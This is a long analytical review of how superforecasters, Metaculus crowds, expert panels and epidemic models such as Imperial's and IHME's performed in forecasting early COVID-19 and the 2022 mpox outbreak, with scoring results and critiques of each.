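Some superforecasters also published ranges of their own. Chivers (2020), a science writer, describes a forecast that Tom Liptay made on 25 March, the day of the thousandth US death. Liptay's 80% range for total US deaths on 13 April was 3,000 to 50,000, with a best guess of 12,000. The best guess was too low by almost half, but the actual figure, 22,108, fell within his range. Liptay told Chivers that early in the outbreak a sensible range ran from very few US deaths to millions.

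The results Good Judgment advertises most are about reopening. *COVID-19* (2022), the company's own evaluation, scores nine questions about when ordinary life would resume, using the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2. The superforecasters scored 0.007 both on when New York City's schools would reopen and on when professional baseball or American football would return, which means they were almost certain of the right answer from the first day. They scored 0.043 on Disney's Magic Kingdom, which some analysts then expected to stay closed until 2021. Their average over all nine questions was about 0.10.

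The superforecasters' weakest score was 0.298, on when fans would next attend a match in the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league. They favoured the right answer in July but moved away from it in mid-August, after Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out spectators. Clubs did admit limited crowds in September.

None of these questions was asked early in the pandemic. Five of the nine opened on 24 April, twelve weeks after WHO declared an emergency, and the last opened in February 2021. They were also a different kind of problem from predicting how fast infections would double. A superforecaster asked about Disney World could answer without a view on that, by considering Disney's already reopened Shanghai park, the money at stake and Florida's relaxed politics. Good Judgment compares its team with officials and journalists quoted in the press, who seldom gave probabilities. No second group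 of forecasters answered the same questions, so the scores show that the team was accurate but not how much of its accuracy was due to easy questions.

### Metaculus beside the experts

Metaculus users gave high outcomes more weight than Good Judgment's team did, at least in the long run. A comment under *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, a forum post from late January, reports that the Metaculus community gave about a 3% chance to more than 100 million deaths before 2021. A few weeks later, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the same chance to 200,000 cases. The Metaculus figure was probably too high, but the people who gave it clearly understood that a new respiratory virus might infect most of the world.

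Question-writers at first underestimated how far the virus might spread. Metaculus' *How many human infections of the 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020), from 19 January, had an upper limit of 100,000 infections for the whole year. Its replacement, Metaculus' *How many infections of COVID-19 will be estimated to have occurred* (2020), allowed anything from 50,000 to a billion. When it closed on 28 March, two days past the early window, the median forecast was 331 million, with a 29% chance of more than a billion, and the answer was more than a billion.

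In its shorter-term forecasts, the Metaculus crowd underestimated case numbers, much as other forecasters did. On the question about cases outside China, which opened on 7 February, the median was still 14% too low the day before the deadline, and the crowd's average score while the question was open was worse than chance.

The closest match to the experts' mid-March forecast is Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of novel coronavirus will be reported* (2020), about cases in the Americas by 27 March. The final median was 98,700, and the count was 81,137. The experts were much further off, with an average of 20,000 for a US count first given as 122,653, but they answered almost two weeks ahead, whereas the Metaculus figure dates from the end of the question, when the previous day's count was already 75,712. One participant recalled that in mid-March the Metaculus median was about six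 times too low, roughly the same error as the experts'.

Metaculus users began answering some of the same questions as McAndrew and Reich's panel in late April, which allowed a fairer comparison, though the first weeks of the crisis had passed. In its own write-up, Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.30 against the experts' 0.66 on four questions about case counts. These exclude a question about 26 April, which Metaculus had annulled because its users disagreed over which day's spreadsheet would settle it. In a second set of four that includes that question, the gap narrows to 0.51 against 0.73. On four questions answered with a number, the median Metaculus forecast was off by 11.2% on average and the experts' by 25.8%. Each group was more accurate on two of the four, and most of the difference came from a single question about Georgia, where the experts were off by 58% and Metaculus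 by 6.5%.

A commenter on *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts* attributes these results to the amateurs' better estimate of how many people were already infected. The commenter argues that a better understanding of politics can't explain them, since a new policy takes more than a week to change the case count. The infection explanation seems plausible, but eight or nine questions from one month are too few to establish it.

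### The argument over the 3%

Alexander did not blame the superforecasters, arguing in his post that the scale of the pandemic was really hard to predict in mid-February and that the best predictive institutions, including the stock market, had missed it. In his view, journalists and officials failed by treating "probably not a disaster" as "not a disaster", when a 10% chance of a catastrophe was reason enough to stockpile supplies and cancel large gatherings.

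Alexander gives the example of the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that the virus likely would not become a nightmare pandemic, and soon afterwards urged her readers to prepare for one. As a prediction, the first statement was wrong, but the advice was right. He also praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who gave a similar warning about Ebola in 2014. She quoted a projection of a million cases, and there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because she was warning that the epidemic might get that bad.

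Chivers makes nearly the same case against the British government and against his own early articles. He adds that people fail to act on such odds partly because it is safer to say what everyone else is saying. An official who warns about every 10% risk will look foolish nine times out of ten.

They are right up to a point. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, is greater than the precaution's cost. At 3% the preventable loss has to be more than 33 times the cost, and at 20% more than five times. Buying masks and extra food in February was easily worthwhile at either probability. Closing schools or borders might be justified at 20% but not at 3%, so the accuracy of the forecast matters a lot for expensive measures, and Alexander's argument is no excuse for a bad one. The 3% was also only the probability of passing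 200,000 confirmed cases by a certain Friday. The virus could have reached that number later and still killed millions, so a government would have been wrong to use the 3% as its estimate of the danger.

Others thought the forecasters had made an avoidable mistake. The Winton Centre treated the 3% as overconfidence, and some criticism came from inside the team. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville* (30 April 2020), de Neufville, a superforecaster, said that people are terrible at thinking about exponential growth and that this was to some extent true of superforecasts. He said the team had argued about it on its own platform, and that the good forecasters fitted an exponential curve and worried little about the details.

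His rule would have helped in March, when anyone who extended the recent growth in cases outside China would have taken 200,000 seriously. It works much worse over longer periods. Confirmed cases rose from 2,798 on 27 January to more than 24,000 about nine days later, and growth at that rate would have produced more than 900 million cases by 20 March. Outbreaks slow down, as China's did and as mpox did in 2022. On 20 February a forecaster had to allow both for containment everywhere and for uncontrolled growth outside China, and 3% gave far too little weight to the second. The information was public. The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out on his blog, Windows on Theory, that on 25 January Imperial College had estimated that each infected person passed the virus to 2.6 others.

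Alexander seems right that nobody could have known in mid-February, and about cheap precautions. His claim that the forecasters were doing about as well as anyone could is less convincing. In the same post he asks journalists whether they were sure they wanted to put the chance of a disaster outside China below 10%, yet the forecasters he defends had given a much milder outcome a 3% chance.

### Which questions and which results

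Any assessment of the platforms depends on which questions people wrote for them. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open opened a question about how many deaths WHO would have reported by 1 June. The count was then 2,009, and the highest available answer was "more than 5,500". The WHO count passed 5,500 on 15 March, eleven weeks before the deadline. Forecasters can infer from such a list of answers what the question-writer considers extreme, and those who expected 6,000 deaths get the same credit as those who expected 300,000.

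Critics were also selective in their evidence. The 3% forecast is famous because it failed. On the same day in January, the same workshop asked how many US states would have cases by 28 February, and Good Judgment Open (2020) gave a 95% probability to the correct range, five to eleven states. Few people remember this forecast, which was partly lucky because American laboratories were testing so few people that most infections went uncounted.

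The favourable results mostly reached the public through Good Judgment or through journalists who had talked to the company. Axios' *The superforecasting guide to accurately predicting the coronavirus* (2020) praised the forecasts about baseball and Disney World that August. Good Judgment's 2022 evaluation quoted Axios, along with the phrase "eerily accurate predictions" from the Time article that had counted the wrong range as a success. In *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, Aguirre, Laughlin and Dempsey, two of whom had co-founded Metaculus, promoted the site by citing its more than 18,000 new predictions, a measure of how much it was used.

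Good Judgment's evaluation says its superforecasters answered more than 40 questions about COVID-19 that settled between March 2020 and August 2021, including questions about cases, deaths and vaccines, but it scores only the nine about reopening. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains that many of the other forecasts were public at the time because a charitable funder had paid for them. One reader tried to save the web page almost daily in the last week of March and later found that the copies did not contain the estimates. But the company's site displayed each question's history, so an outsider could have scored the whole set.

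## Crowd forecasts against simple models in the 2022 mpox outbreak

Metaculus users forecast another outbreak in May 2022, and this time researchers began collecting the forecasts in its second week. Britain had reported a case of mpox, then called monkeypox, on 7 May, in someone who had recently travelled to Nigeria. Spain, Portugal and the United States each confirmed cases on 18 May. The early window runs to about mid-July.

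Mpox was only partly unprecedented. Doctors had recorded it in Central and West Africa since at least the 1970s, and smallpox vaccines gave some protection against it. But *Real-time forecasting the trajectory of monkeypox outbreaks* (Bleichrodt, Dahal and colleagues, 2023) counts only seven countries with a history of cases, compared with 110 that had reported them by 23 November 2022. In the new countries the virus spread mostly through sexual and other close contact between men, and nobody had good data on how fast it would spread that way. *Nowcasting and Forecasting the 2022 U.S. Mpox Outbreak* (Charniga, Madewell and colleagues, 2023) reports that modellers at the CDC had to start with an estimate of the time between one case and the next based largely on household spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Forecasters could compare the outbreak with earlier mpox outbreaks, which were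 far smaller, or with COVID-19.

### The first five days

McAndrew, who had run the weekly expert surveys in 2020, worked with Metaculus on a set of mpox questions that opened on 19 May. *Early human judgment forecasts of human monkeypox, May 2022* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2022) reports the crowd's forecasts as of 24 May, after 686 predictions, including 328 revisions.

| Question | Crowd's probabilities on 24 May | Outcome |
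|---|---|---|
| US cases by 1 July | 10–100: 56%; 100–1,000: 37%; 1,000 or more: 3% | 395 |
| Canadian cases by 1 July | under 100: 51%; 100–1,000: 48% | 294 |
| European cases by 1 July | 500–1,000: 32%; 2,000 or more: 23% | 4,870 |
| US states with a case by 1 July | under 10: 34%; 10–20: 33%; 20–30: 20%; 30 or more: 13% | at least 27 |
| Countries with a case by 31 July | 30–100: 75%; 100 or more: 9% | 79 |
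| Infections worldwide in 2022 | 1,000–10,000: 51%; 10,000 or more: 46% | over 80,000 confirmed |
| Deaths worldwide in 2022 | 100–1,000: 59%; 1,000 or more: 23% | not settled |

The European figure comes from Metaculus' *What will be the total number of confirmed and suspected monkeypox cases* (2022), and the other case counts come from its US and Canadian versions. The number of countries comes from Metaculus' *How many countries will confirm at least one case of monkeypox*. The figure for US states is a participant's count on 28 June, three days before the deadline.

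The crowd tended to underestimate cases. It thought the United States would probably have fewer than 100 by July, and it gave only a 23% chance to the range that turned out to be correct for Europe. But these errors were much smaller than that of Good Judgment's team, which gave a 3% chance to 200,000 COVID-19 cases. The mpox ranges were also very wide, often spanning a factor of ten, so a forecaster could pick the right one without knowing much.

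On two questions, the crowd did worse on the fifth day than on the first. Its median forecast for the number of US states with cases fell from 35 to 14, and its probability that WHO would declare an emergency fell from above 80% to about 25%. At least 27 states had cases by the deadline, and WHO declared an emergency in July. The first forecasters may have been thinking of COVID-19, and later ones may have known more about mpox.

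The crowd seems to have made the opposite error on deaths. In mid-June 2022, Metaculus users expected 17,000 cases and 400 deaths that year, or about 2.4 deaths per 100 cases, according to *Mantic Monday* (2022), a forecasting round-up on the blog Astral Codex Ten. By May 2024, countries outside the virus's usual range had reported 92,982 cases and 163 deaths, or about 0.2 deaths per 100 cases, according to *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* (Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues, 2024). The comparison is rough because the Metaculus questions asked for estimated totals that include Africa. The British public made the same errors about COVID-19 in April 2020, guessing too few infections and too high a fatality rate.

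*How many human infections of monkeypox will be estimated to have occurred* (Gaia and Tamay, 2022) asked about estimated infections worldwide, not confirmed cases, and Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" in 2025. Confirmed counts were also uncertain. On 1 July one participant found 5,762 European cases in the tracking spreadsheet, while Metaculus used 4,870. A forecaster writing in the magazine Asterisk (2022) reports that the CDC's US total for 3 July was 563 when first consulted and 1,219 by October, after late reports had arrived. The crowd's 3% forecast for more than 1,000 US cases by 1 July looks worse given the revised total.

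### The crowd against three simple models

*Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 1,275 forecasts that 442 people made between 19 May and 31 July on six questions (the table's first five and the WHO declaration). The forecasters were mostly ordinary Metaculus users. The researchers, some of whom worked for Metaculus, also emailed specialists in disease modelling, but only one said they had taken part.

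For the five counts, they combined the forecasts into a linear pool and compared it with three models, refitted every week:

- The random walk's central forecast for any later date is the latest reported figure, with a range that widens as the date gets further away.
- The autoregressive model multiplies each week's figure by a constant, estimated from the data, to get the next week's.
- The doubling-time model fits a curve that doubles at fixed intervals and never falls.

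McAndrew and colleagues chose these baseline models to represent how a person might extrapolate, not as serious attempts to predict mpox. They describe the autoregressive model as a linear trend, although a constant multiplier above one produces exponential growth.

The crowd beat the random walk, autoregressive and doubling-time models on forecasts two to eight weeks ahead, measured by both the error of its median forecast and the weighted interval score. On forecasts one week ahead, it beat all but the random walk.

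All five counts were running totals, so the random walk's central forecast was that there would be no new cases and that no new state or country would report one. That forecast was reasonable over one week but very poor over eight, and anyone who expected the outbreak to keep growing should have beaten it over two months. The doubling-time model was a better test in principle because it allowed for growth, but in late May only a few weekly figures were available to fit it.

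The random walk may also have been too weak a baseline. Its starting assumption for the variance of weekly changes had a mean of 1, which suits a count that moves by about one a week. Cases were soon rising by hundreds, and with so little data this assumption probably kept the model's ranges too narrow. That would worsen its weighted interval score, though it can't explain the larger error of its median. However, the models had one advantage over the crowd, because the researchers fitted them afterwards to data that was no longer being revised.

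The main weakness is the one that McAndrew and colleagues stress themselves, the small number of questions, all of them about one outbreak.

### Low guesses and wide ranges

For all five counts, the average of individual forecasters' medians was below the outcome throughout the last three weeks, except in the final days for Canada, when it was slightly too high. The pool's median got closer to the outcome as the date approached, but its 80% interval did not narrow to match.

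Some of that width was unreasonable. A week before the deadline Canada had 260 cases, yet the pool still put a tenth of its probability below 38. Metaculus made forecasters give every range some probability, even ranges the count had already passed. One participant, who put the current count at about 70, complained that about 35% of the crowd's probability was on impossible numbers. This misplaced probability probably explains why the crowd did worse than the random walk at one week, when the latest count was already close to the final one.

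One of the two mechanisms McAndrew and colleagues propose is that people anchored on the latest report. Forecasters' most likely values tended to be higher when the latest count was higher, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.76 in the last three weeks and mostly around 0.3 to 0.4 earlier. The correlations alone are weak evidence, since someone who always predicted double the latest count would show a perfect correlation without anchoring. The better evidence is that the forecasts followed the latest count and were also too low, as happens when people underestimate growth.

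The other mechanism is the input scale. For the three case counts, Metaculus users set their forecasts by dragging handles along a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. Suppose a forecaster centres a forecast on 100 cases and drags the ends of a 90% interval equally far out, to 25 and 400. The curve looks symmetrical on the screen, but on an ordinary scale it has a long upper tail and its most likely value is only about 60. A forecaster who meant "100, give or take 75" should have set the interval at 25 to 175.

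With an outcome of 294, as in Canada, the accidental interval of 25 to 400 scores much better than the interval of 25 to 175. Using the formula for a single 90% interval, their weighted interval scores are 77 and 149, where lower is better. Had the outcome been 100, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 5 against 12.5. When most people underestimate an outbreak, a tool that stretches everyone's upper tail will improve their scores even if they didn't intend the wider range.

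The crowd's wide range of forecasts may have been deliberate. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so it is sensible to allow for a quarter or four times as many cases as expected. But some of the probability the crowd gave to very high counts is hard to defend as anyone's considered opinion. In mid-June its median forecast was 17,000 cases worldwide, and Astral Codex Ten noted that it also gave a 2% chance to more than 500 million, about as many as all recorded COVID-19 infections. The blog asked whether forecasters really believed this or a few people had entered huge numbers without much thought.

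The statistical evidence for the scale effect is also weak. Forecasts on the logarithmic scale had better relative scores, but the estimated difference was −0.21 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.48 to 0.08, which includes zero. All three questions on the logarithmic scale were about cases and both on the ordinary scale were about places, so the subject could explain the difference as easily as the scale. McAndrew and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment that asks the same question on both scales.

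Old forecasts may also have widened the ranges. People typically made their first forecast within two weeks of a question's opening and their last about a week later, and the pool weighted forecasts from May and late June equally. The question about countries was an exception, since people kept revising their forecasts for about eight weeks. It was also on the ordinary scale, where forecasts did narrow, so frequent revision may partly explain the narrowing.

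### Forecasting WHO's decision

WHO declared mpox a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, its highest alert at the time, on 23 July. The researchers left the question about this declaration out of the comparison with models because a model of case counts doesn't predict officials' decisions.

| Date | Crowd's probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May, when the question opened | above 80% | below 0.04 |
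| 24 May | about 25% | 0.56 |
| Three, two and one weeks before the declaration | 39%, 39%, 40% | 0.36–0.37 |
| Metaculus' own final figure | 60% | 0.16 |

The median forecast changes surprisingly little across the middle rows. PAHO's *Epidemiological Update on Monkeypox* (2022), from WHO's regional office for the Americas, counted 7,892 confirmed cases in 63 countries by 7 July, up 41.6% in a week. At that rate the total doubles every two weeks, yet the median moved by one percentage point. Individual forecasts in those weeks mostly ranged from 15% to 70%. Forecasting was difficult partly because the outcome depended on officials as well as the virus. One participant linked to an account of a vote in which WHO's advisory committee had not recommended a declaration.

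The 60% comes from Metaculus' *Will WHO declare the spread of monkeypox a Public Health Emergency* (2022), and the 40% comes from the same crowd. McAndrew and colleagues weighted all forecasts equally, while a platform can give more weight to recent forecasts or to people with good records. If three people answered 20%, 30% and 35% in May and did not update, and two others answered 60% and 70% in July, the ordinary median is 35%. If each May forecast counts for a fifth of a July one, the weighted median is 60%. The platform's figure also dates from the end of the question, so late revisions may explain some of the gap.

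In this case, the choice of aggregate and day changes the crowd's Brier score by more than a factor of two, and it changes whether the crowd thought the declaration likely. Anyone who quotes "the crowd's forecast" therefore needs to specify the aggregate and the day.

A second crowd, on the US forecasting platform INFER, was less confident. Burton (2022), in *Monkeypox*, reports that it was asked whether WHO would declare any new emergency between August 2021 and July 2022. The consensus never rose above 46% and ended at nearly 30%. A lower figure than on Metaculus was reasonable, because WHO might have acted after INFER's 31 July deadline, whereas the Metaculus question ran to the end of the year. INFER forecasters who had updated more than ten times gave forecasts 15% higher than the consensus and scored better. Burton blames the low consensus on the crowd's preoccupation with COVID-19,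 which was still the most common word in its written reasons at the end.

### Errors after growth slowed

Forecasts of the worldwide total rose all summer. On 20 May, the median Metaculus forecast was 10,400 infections in *How many human infections of monkeypox will be estimated to have occurred* (Gaia, 2022), an early version of the question that closed after a day. At the end of June, about ten experienced forecasters assembled by the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a median of 45,000 and an 80% range of 13,500 to 525,000, published by UnHerd (2022) on 7 July. One panellist thought the total would be no higher than 80,000. Another gave a 10% chance of more than 30 million because the virus might mutate and spread through the air.

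By 8 August the world had confirmed more than 30,000 cases, and the median forecast in Swift Centre's *Monkeypox outlook* (2022) had jumped to 392,500 infections. This was after the early window, and the timing was unlucky because weekly cases had peaked in Germany in late June and in England in mid-July, and were peaking in the United States in August. One panellist remarked that British growth now looked linear. By 23 November the world had confirmed 80,899 cases. The forecast can't be scored exactly because it included uncounted infections, but it would be right only if about four in five infections went unconfirmed.

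The forecaster in Asterisk made a similar mistake with the US count and explained it candidly. The CDC's count had grown 11.7-fold in a month, from 563 cases on 3 July to 6,599 on 3 August. The forecaster rounded this down to tenfold and projected about 66,000 cases by 3 September. The forecaster then lowered the estimate to 50,000 by the end of August, guessing that exponential growth would stop late in the month, and doubled that to 100,000 for the whole year. The actual count was 22,843 on 9 September and 29,921 at the end of December. All three estimates were roughly three times the actual count.

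The mistake was to assume that August would resemble July. Organisers suspended sex parties, men at risk cut down on new partners, and a change in injection technique stretched the limited vaccine supply up to five times further. The forecaster admits to having had COVID-19 in mind and to underestimating how fast a community with decades of experience of HIV would respond. Late reporting does not explain the error. The corrected counts rose from 1,219 on 3 July to 9,933 on 3 August, a factor of only 8.1, but applying that factor to the corrected August count gives about 81,000, which is even further off.

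The article appeared only after the August forecast had failed, so it is a selected case. It also contains a revised forecast from September of 30,000 cases by the end of the year, which assumed that the decline would mirror the rise and was almost exactly right.

Statistical models had trouble around the turning point as well. From late July to mid-October, Bleichrodt, Dahal and colleagues each week forecast the next four weeks with a model that adds up overlapping waves, each of which grows and then levels off. In Canada, France, England and Germany, the 95% intervals contained only 25% to 75% of outcomes in the early rounds and all of them in the later ones. These results are evidence that the forecasts were overconfident near the peak, but coverage doesn't show whether they were too high or too low.

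Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues later compared twelve models in hindsight. They found that standard statistical methods did best most often while cases were rising, and that the wave models were better once cases had peaked. They caution that few of their forecasts fell in the rising phase.

The CDC's experience was similar, and some of it dates from the early weeks. Charniga and colleagues checked one-week forecasts from the agency's main model on eight dates. The model was more accurate than a naive regression in every phase of the outbreak except the first, tested on 13 and 27 June. In June the model relied on an estimate of the time between linked cases based on only 17 pairs of British patients, with a plausible range of 6 to 21 days. By early July some of the worst-hit states and cities were posting more cases on their websites than they had reported to the CDC, and the modellers had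 to read numbers off published graphs.

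## Evaluations of epidemic models in the first wave of COVID-19

By 16 January 2020 Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases of the new coronavirus. Thailand had also found two cases and Japan one, all in travellers from the city. *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2020) used those three cases to estimate that about 1,700 people in Wuhan had already become ill enough to need hospital care. The Imperial College London team published this version on 17 January, two weeks before WHO declared an emergency. It was one of the earliest and best quantitative estimates of the pandemic.

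### Counting an outbreak from three travellers

Wuhan's airport served an area of about 19 million people, and about 3,300 passengers a day flew abroad from it, so a resident's chance of flying abroad on a given day was about 1 in 5,760. Imai and colleagues assumed that an infection took ten days, on average, to be detected, which gave an infected person about a 1 in 575 chance of leaving the country in that time. Three patients abroad therefore implied about 1,700 altogether. The 95% range was wide, from 427 to 4,471, because the number of patients abroad could easily have been one or six.

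The inputs were rough. Nobody knew the incubation period, so the team borrowed it from SARS and from MERS, another coronavirus disease. The estimate fell to 996 cases if the airport served only the city's 11 million people, and to 1,149, with a lower limit of 190, if there were two exported cases instead of three. Even 190 was more than four times the 44 cases that health authorities had reported worldwide. The conclusion that most serious cases in Wuhan were going undetected therefore held under every change the team tried.

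On 22 January, Imai and colleagues used seven exported cases to raise the estimate of people who had fallen ill by 18 January to 4,000, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. China had confirmed 440 cases. The team warned readers not to conclude that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because seven cases were too few to estimate a growth rate.

In February China's disease-control centre counted 757 confirmed cases with symptoms starting by 10 January and 6,174 by 20 January. If cases grew exponentially at a steady rate between those dates, the count would have been about 1,150 on 12 January and 4,100 on 18 January. Imperial's estimates for those two dates were 1,723 and 4,000. The match is partly luck, since the Chinese figures cover the whole country and omit untested patients. *Estimating the number of undetected COVID-19 cases among travellers from mainland China* (Bhatia, Imai and colleagues,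 2021) later concluded that other countries had probably missed more than half of the infected travellers, which would make the January estimates too low.

In *Nowcasting and forecasting potential domestic and international spread of COVID-2019* (31 January 2020), the Hong Kong team Wu, Leung and Leung estimated that up to 75,800 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by 25 January. Their figure included mild infections, which Imperial had left out. Like Imperial, they worked from cases exported by air, so their estimate is not an independent check on Imperial's.

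Imperial's January estimate was a nowcast of infections that had already happened. Later decisions by governments or travellers could not make it wrong, as they can with an epidemic forecast.

### From a growth rate to a number of deaths

A modeller with a few deaths and a growth rate can produce a forecast in five steps. The figures here are for illustration.

1. Work backwards from deaths to infections. If one infected person in a hundred dies, about three weeks after infection, ten deaths today mean that about 1,000 people caught the virus on a day three weeks ago.
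2. Bring that figure up to date. If infections double every 3.5 days, they have doubled six times since, so about 64,000 people are catching the virus today.
3. Project deaths three weeks ahead. One in a hundred of those 64,000 will die, so there will be about 640 deaths a day.
4. Slow the growth as people become immune. The simplest model, called SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered), assumes that anyone can infect anyone else. If each case at first infects 2.6 others, Imperial's estimate that January, about 90% of people eventually catch the virus.
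5. Apply the fatality rate to the total. In a country of 60 million, 90% infected and 1% of those dying gives 540,000 deaths.

A small error in the doubling time leads to a large error in projected infections. Over six weeks, infections that double every 3.5 days multiply by 4,096, while those that double every 3 days multiply by 16,384, four times as much. Early estimates were uncertain by much more than half a day. *Risk for Transportation of 2019 Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19) from Wuhan to Cities* gives a doubling time of 7.38 days in Wuhan, with a 95% range of 5.58 to 8.92. Over six weeks, infections would multiply by about 185 at the low end of that range and about 26 at the high end.

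The eventual size of an uncontrolled epidemic is less sensitive to growth than short-term forecasts are. LSHTM's *Coronavirus outbreak estimated to peak in Wuhan mid-late February 2020* (2020), a news release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, estimated that each case in Wuhan infected between 1.5 and 4.5 people before the January travel restrictions. In the SIR model, 58% of people are eventually infected at the lower value and 99% at the higher, less than a twofold difference. An error in the fatality rate, however, changes every forecast of deaths in direct proportion. A team can therefore be badly wrong about next month and roughly right about the worst case, or the reverse.

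### Imperial's March scenarios

On 16 March 2020, the Imperial group published projections that became the best-known of the pandemic. Its simulation placed people in households, schools and workplaces. The group projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor individuals did anything to slow the spread, a scenario it called unlikely. The sum above gives nearly the same death toll for a country of similar size, so the worst case depended less on the simulation's detail than on the assumptions that most people would catch the virus and that about one in a hundred of them would die.

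The report's figure of 510,000 deaths was for a scenario in which Britain did nothing, but people often judged it as a forecast. Britain had reported 75,346 deaths by the end of 2020, so by that standard the figure was almost seven times too high. The report also modelled strict controls. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) gives the report's figure for those as about 20,000 deaths, which by the same standard was almost four times too low. Neither comparison is fair, because Britain did act, but not with the timing of the strict scenario.

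Imperial's assumption in March that 0.9% of infected people would die can be tested separately. Recchia and colleagues scored their survey using a later estimate of 1.18% for Britain, so Imperial's figure was, if anything, slightly low. Another Imperial team produced the 1.18% estimate, so it is not a fully independent check.

The other main input, the share of people infected, is more doubtful. Ioannidis and colleagues object that many models assumed everyone mixes equally. People with many contacts tend to catch a virus early, and once they are immune it spreads more slowly, so an uncontrolled epidemic ends sooner than such a model implies. Imperial's simulation was less crude, but the objection probably applies to it to some extent. Nobody can measure how much, because no large country let the epidemic run unchecked.

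### IHME's spring forecasts

In the last week of March, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington forecast about 81,000 US deaths over the next four months, with a 95% range of 38,000 to 162,000, and fewer than ten deaths a day by early June. The country had counted 122,700 deaths by 30 June, according to Ioannidis and colleagues. That total was still within the range with a month to go, but the forecast for early June was far too low, as 731 people died on 1 June.

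IHME's first model fitted a bell-shaped curve to daily deaths rather than simulating infection. It used Wuhan's experience to help place the peak and assumed that distancing would continue. A bell curve falls as fast as it rises, but American deaths fell more slowly than they had risen.

IHME's short-range forecasts also did badly. In a preprint that April, Marchant, Cripps, Tanner and others compared its next-day forecasts of deaths in each state with the outcomes. Deaths fell outside the 95% intervals as much as 70% of the time, rather than the expected 5%. IHME's later intervals contained more outcomes, largely because they were wider. Its 31 March forecasts of intensive-care beds for New York were far too high at first and then too low. Those for California showed a peak that never came.

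A similar test is less convincing. Ioannidis and colleagues report that, for most states, four models, including IHME's, forecast the next day's deaths to within 10% less than 20% of the time. But deaths vary by chance from day to day. In a state that expects four deaths a day, exactly four people will die on only about one day in five. Even a forecaster who knew the true rate and forecast four deaths would therefore miss by more than 10% about 80% of the time. Prediction intervals are supposed to allow for this variation, so the coverage result is much stronger evidence against IHME.

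*A case study in model failure*, by Chin, Samia and colleagues, examined forecasts for New York from 25 March. Only one of the four models had prediction intervals with roughly the right coverage, and its forecasts began on 16 April, after officials had made the main decisions. The models were also fitted to different records of daily deaths, which disagreed substantially, so some of the apparent error came from differences in the data.

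### Comparing many models

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts for the CDC in April 2020. Its evaluations are much larger than those of the Imperial or IHME models, but none of them covers the first eight weeks.

Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, compared eight teams that submitted forecasts of total US deaths every week from 20 June 2020 to 20 March 2021. They call the period up to 31 October the first wave, although it began almost five months after WHO's declaration. Their baseline model extended a quadratic curve fitted to the last five weekly totals.

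| Horizon | June to October 2020 | November 2020 to March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | No team beat the curve; several were significantly worse | No team beat the curve; most were significantly worse |
| Two weeks | Mostly no clear difference | Mostly no clear difference; one team was clearly worse |
| Three and four weeks | Two teams and both equal-weight combinations were significantly better | No team or combination was significantly better |

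The curve was hard to beat over one week because a running total changes little in that time, which also made "no change" hard to beat in the mpox outbreak. Over four weeks, the curve's errors were about twice as variable as those of the CDC's combined forecast. Each period had only 20 weekly results, and errors tended to persist from one week to the next, so a difference had to be large to be statistically significant.

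The equal-weight combinations were among the best forecasts, even though they included every team's errors. Coroneo and colleagues point out that equal weights suit a new epidemic, because no team has a track record from which to calculate better ones. But the teams' forecasts were on average too low, and averaging does not remove an error that forecasts share, so the combinations were too low as well.

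The Hub's own evaluation (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) covered 27 models from April 2020 to October 2021. About two-thirds of them were more accurate than a naive baseline, and the Hub's combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. This is good evidence that combining models works once an epidemic is well under way. For the first weeks, the closest evidence comes from McAndrew and Reich's expert panel. Its pooled forecast also ranked above most of its members' forecasts but was still far off in mid-March.

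People sometimes did better than the combined models. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, collected forecasts from researchers and volunteers between October 2020 and March 2021. Two weeks ahead, the crowd's forecasts scored 11% better than the combined models for cases but 26% worse for deaths, measured by weighted interval score. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can use, while cases depend on behaviour and policy. Bosse and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which people beat computer models at forecasting American flu seasons but did slightly worse on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus then new to most of the Americas. Human judgement may therefore help less when a disease is unfamiliar, though one outbreak is weak evidence.

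### The argument that forecasting failed

In June 2020 the statistician John Ioannidis and the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb each argued that COVID-19 forecasting had failed. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considers forecasts necessary but thinks these were unreliable, while Taleb objects to basing any decision on a single forecast number.

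Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner rely largely on a list of forecasts and their outcomes. All but one of the forecasts below were made after the early window, and the New York projection is hard to date exactly.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York State, spring 2020 | Up to 140,000 hospital beds needed | 18,569 patients in hospital on 10 April |
| Massachusetts General Hospital, 24 April | Lifting Georgia's restrictions "can result in over 23,000 deaths" | 896 deaths in a month |
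| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 3 May | 350,000 US deaths by the end of June | 122,700 |
| US government document, 4 May | About 3,000 US deaths a day on 1 June | 731 |
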